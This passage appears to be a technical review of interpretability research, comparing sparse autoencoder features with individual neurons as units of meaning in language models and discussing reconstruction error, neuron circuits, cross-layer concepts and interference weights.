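The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Larger dictionaries would gradually explain this remainder if it consisted only of rare concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the remainder in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into features missing from the dictionary, error that is a linear function of the activation, and nonlinear error.

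A linear function of the activation predicted much of the dictionary's reconstruction error, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary is missing concepts. An autoencoder that returned every activation at 90% of its length would leave an error of exactly 0.1 times the activation. A smaller dictionary's error on each token also predicted the size of a larger dictionary's error on the same token, so the same tokens tend to remain hard to reconstruct as dictionaries grow.

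The researchers kept the dictionary fixed and searched for better amounts of each direction than the encoder had computed. This reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. The dictionary may be poor, which would be a flaw in the method. It is also possible that part of the activation is not a sum of a few fixed directions, in which case even a perfect list of directions would not fully describe it.

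### Is there one correct list?

Reconstruction alone can't identify a unique list of directions. The activation 2c + h, with 2 units of "cat" and 1 of "happy", is also 1.5 × (c + h) + 0.5 × (c − h), and every other mixture of the two concepts also has a description in terms of c + h and c − h. A sparsity penalty usually favours c and h if most texts contain only one of the two concepts. But Yao and colleagues point out that sparsity generally reduces this ambiguity without removing it. The preference for few active features is also the researcher's choice, and absorption shows that the sparsest description can differ from the one the model uses.

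Several researchers have therefore stopped looking for a single list of features and treat a dictionary as a description at one level of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe the features as useful categories that can be divided further. Someone studying how a model answers questions about California may need only one San Francisco feature, while someone studying its knowledge of the city may want all eleven. Templeton and colleagues had also wondered whether finding "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal.

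This view fits well with the evidence on feature splitting, but it rules out safety plans that depend on a complete list of features. It also doesn't excuse every failure, since a feature for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short" is a bad description at any level of detail.

Testing which directions affect later layers could settle some cases. In the first-letter task, the probe's direction explained the model's answer on "short" better than the dictionary's division into features did. For San Francisco, one could change each of the eleven directions separately, then change only the part they share, and compare the effects. If later layers respond differently to each direction, the finer features are units that the model uses, but if they respond only to the shared part, the splitting came from the autoencoder. Some later layers might respond to the separate directions and others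 only to the shared part, in which case the model itself would be using the concept at more than one level of detail.

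## Are neurons better units than directions?

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its size, its penalty and its random initialization. A trained model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it, and they leave no reconstruction error. Most interpretability researchers had nevertheless given up on neurons as units of meaning, but several studies in 2026 argued that they gave up too early.

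### The case against neurons

The main objection to using neurons as units is that many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats them as common in language models. It uses several AI agents to separate a neuron's meanings and revise the description of each. In three open models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than those written in a single pass.

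Templeton and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each SAE feature in a random sample, they looked for the neuron whose activity correlated best with it. That correlation was 0.3 or less for 82% of the features. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted activity. The descriptions of SAE features scored higher.

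The correlations are weaker evidence against neurons than they look, because a neuron can have one clear meaning without matching any SAE feature. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a text mentions a pet, and the dictionary has a feature for cats. If cats account for one in twelve of the neuron's activations, and mentions of pets are rare, the correlation between the two is about √(1/12), or 0.29. The 82% figure therefore shows that neurons and SAE features divide the text differently. The second comparison is more direct evidence that neurons are harder to describe, at least from the texts that activate them.

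Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Besides orthogonal features that don't line up with the neurons, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear representations and compositional ones that contain no separate features.

### About 200 neurons for a grammar rule

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with directions by looking for the smallest set of each, called a circuit, that makes Llama 3.1 8B prefer the correct verb form. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

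Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The first test leaves the circuit alone and fixes every other unit at its average value:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with every unit fixed) / (m in the full model − m with every unit fixed)

If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit fixed and 4.6 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The second test, completeness, computes the same fraction with the circuit's units fixed instead. Its ideal value is 0, which means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

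Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier comparisons, in which neurons had looked much worse than SAE features. First, they measured the neurons' own values, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had used the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and each entry mixes the outputs of all the layer's neurons.

The second change was to the method of estimating each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in steps from one sentence of the pair to the other and averages the gradient along the way. This is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds three kinds of factors fixed at their values for a given sentence: the attention proportions, the divisor in each normalization step, and the factor by which each neuron's nonlinearity scales its input. The model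 then behaves almost linearly, so a single gradient is enough. They still tested the resulting circuits on the unaltered model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests, which is roughly as few units as with SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the same neuron at two tokens counts as two units. Neurons also did well when the search used only one sentence from each pair.

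In this comparison, neurons and directions tie on circuit size, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

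They also asked a version of the model trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups:

| Group | Number of neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
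| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

Anthropic had earlier found matching groups in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. The layers also give some information about order, which the similar experiment on Kobe Bryant and Sacramento couldn't provide because it covered only one layer. Neurons for Dallas come early and those for saying "Austin" come last, although the groups in between overlap.

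Multiplying the neurons' values by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the Texas group was suppressed, the model output capitals of other states. Changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These 23 neurons were chosen by hand, so we can't judge from them how clear the other 234 are.

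### Do most neurons have one job?

The strongest claim for neurons in general came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, separates each neuron's positive and negative values, calling the two sides its poles. This matters because many recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors, g and u, and compute

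value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

The first factor acts as a gate. It is close to zero when g · x is very negative and close to g · x when g · x is large and positive. When the gate is open, the sign of the value depends on u · x, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. A description that mixes these two cases could make a neuron with two simple roles look incoherent.

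Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

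Better tools and newer architectures may explain part of this change, and so may a broader idea of what counts as "one job". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how the meanings are related. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against reading the percentage as precise.

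Much of the argument comes from image models, where Cammarata worked on some of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were interpretable. Versions with less capacity had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind, but these neurons did not combine unrelated objects.

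In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

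Using descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, researchers could distinguish passages in which a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

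Their sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete account of a large model's predictions would therefore involve many neurons, however clear each one is. This is consistent with the grammar circuit of 200 neurons, which only had to preserve one choice between two verb forms. These counts don't test the 90% estimate, which is about meaning.

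Another open question is whether the descriptions work on unusual text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. For safety, behaviour on such inputs may matter more than a neuron's typical role.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Older descriptions of neurons mostly relied on the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead interpret the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They use a tool called the J-lens to relate this vector to tokens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

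For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about a password cracker and in another about the author of a Gospel. In both, it contributes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has an obvious common meaning.

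Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning. For example, the output "John" is useful for two unrelated facts, and whether a neuron that promotes it has one job or two depends on whether we count outputs or the situations in which they are useful.

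In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them without training a new detector or steering vector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. Because a neuron's output vector is itself a direction, the steering result is also a success for steering along directions.

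### Units of computation and units of storage

The findings are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes how the model computes information from how it stores it. A neuron reads the stream along one direction, or two if it is gated, and adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. That contribution has the same form as one term in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. But the model carries out the neuron's addition as a step in its computation, whereas the autoencoder's term describes part of what the stream contains after many such steps.

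Suppose a "pet" neuron writes along (1, 0, 0) and a "feline" neuron along (0, 1, 0). A text about a pet cat gives them values of 1.2 and 1.6, and together they add

1.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0)

That is 2 units of the "cat" direction from the earlier examples, although no neuron writes along it. A dog activates only the first neuron and a lion only the second. If cats are common enough in the text, a sparse autoencoder may learn the cat direction as a feature, which would correlate poorly with either neuron. Both descriptions would be correct, since the neurons explain how the model produced the vector and the direction is what a later layer can read from it.

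Superposition may also affect neurons and the residual stream differently. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition among the neurons as well would create too much noise. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has entries, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. This expectation is based partly on toy models, but it would explain how neurons can have distinct functions while features overlap in the stream.

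Neurons can't replace directions entirely, because attention heads also write to the stream and have no MLP neurons. When a head copies "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", a list of active neurons doesn't include the transfer. A direction in the stream can represent the result regardless of which component wrote it.

### Where the accounts still disagree

The distinction between computing and storing doesn't resolve every conflict. Templeton and colleagues found random neurons harder to describe than random SAE features, while Tigges and colleagues described most neurons briefly and accurately, but the two studies used different models, tools and tests. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixture-of-experts layers may also be sparser by design. A fair comparison would take neurons and SAE features from the same model, have the same agents describe both, and test the descriptions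 on the same new text, including text where each unit should be inactive.

Beyond claiming that neurons are useful, Cammarata expects a network that runs out of neurons to merge related features into broader ones. On the superposition account, the network would instead put unrelated features together, because they seldom occur at the same time. One could test this by training language models that differ only in the number of neurons and following the same concepts through them. If "cat" and "car" come to share a neuron's output in the smaller models, that would support superposition, whereas a neuron for vehicles in general would support Cammarata's view. The evidence from the image models supports Cammarata's view, but an image model's neurons may not be a good guide to a language model's.

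### Concepts spread across layers

Neurons and directions share another problem. Training rewards correct outputs largely regardless of which layer produces them, so a model may build one concept from contributions in several layers. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They chose to study the residual stream, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Each neuron belongs to one layer, but the "capital" group in the Dallas example has neurons in six layers, from 3 to 20. A study of any one layer would find only part of the group. Grouping neurons brings back some of the choices that made dictionaries hard to trust, because someone has to decide which neurons belong together, as Arora and colleagues did by hand.

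Shone and Dunlap's other results make this look more manageable. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so contributions from different layers are at least comparable. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, which suggests that one can read a distributed fact piece by piece, though no single neuron is the unit for it.

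### Connections that the model doesn't use

Even if we know what each unit means, we still don't know which units work together. If one unit writes along w and another reads along r, the strength of the direct connection between them is r · w. Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the model never stores it as a separate number. In a crowded stream, w and r will often overlap by accident. The result is an interference weight, a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

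In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 entries and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the layer's output from its input. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

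The clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The connection runs from an input token to an output token without passing through a neuron or a learned feature, so a better set of neurons or features would not remove it.

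Turner and colleagues measured a weight's helpfulness by how much the loss rises without it. They also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities. For a weight that adds an amount a to the score of one token with probability p, it is the average over the text of

½ × a² × p × (1 − p)

A weight that adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.0045. One that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, almost 18 times as much. The large weight to "utions" therefore matters little. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and put "E" second, after "T", which is a more common continuation.

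Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. But the remaining model was still complex. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference.

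Methods such as RelP partly avoid the problem by measuring connections on one prompt at a time, where a weight from an inactive unit has no effect, but the resulting explanation covers only that prompt. Turner and colleagues suspect that their units are the main obstacle to a simpler account of the whole model, and suggest that better units would let researchers discard the vast majority of weights. Running the same test with the 1,024 neurons in place of the transcoder's features would show which version needs fewer weights for the same loss.
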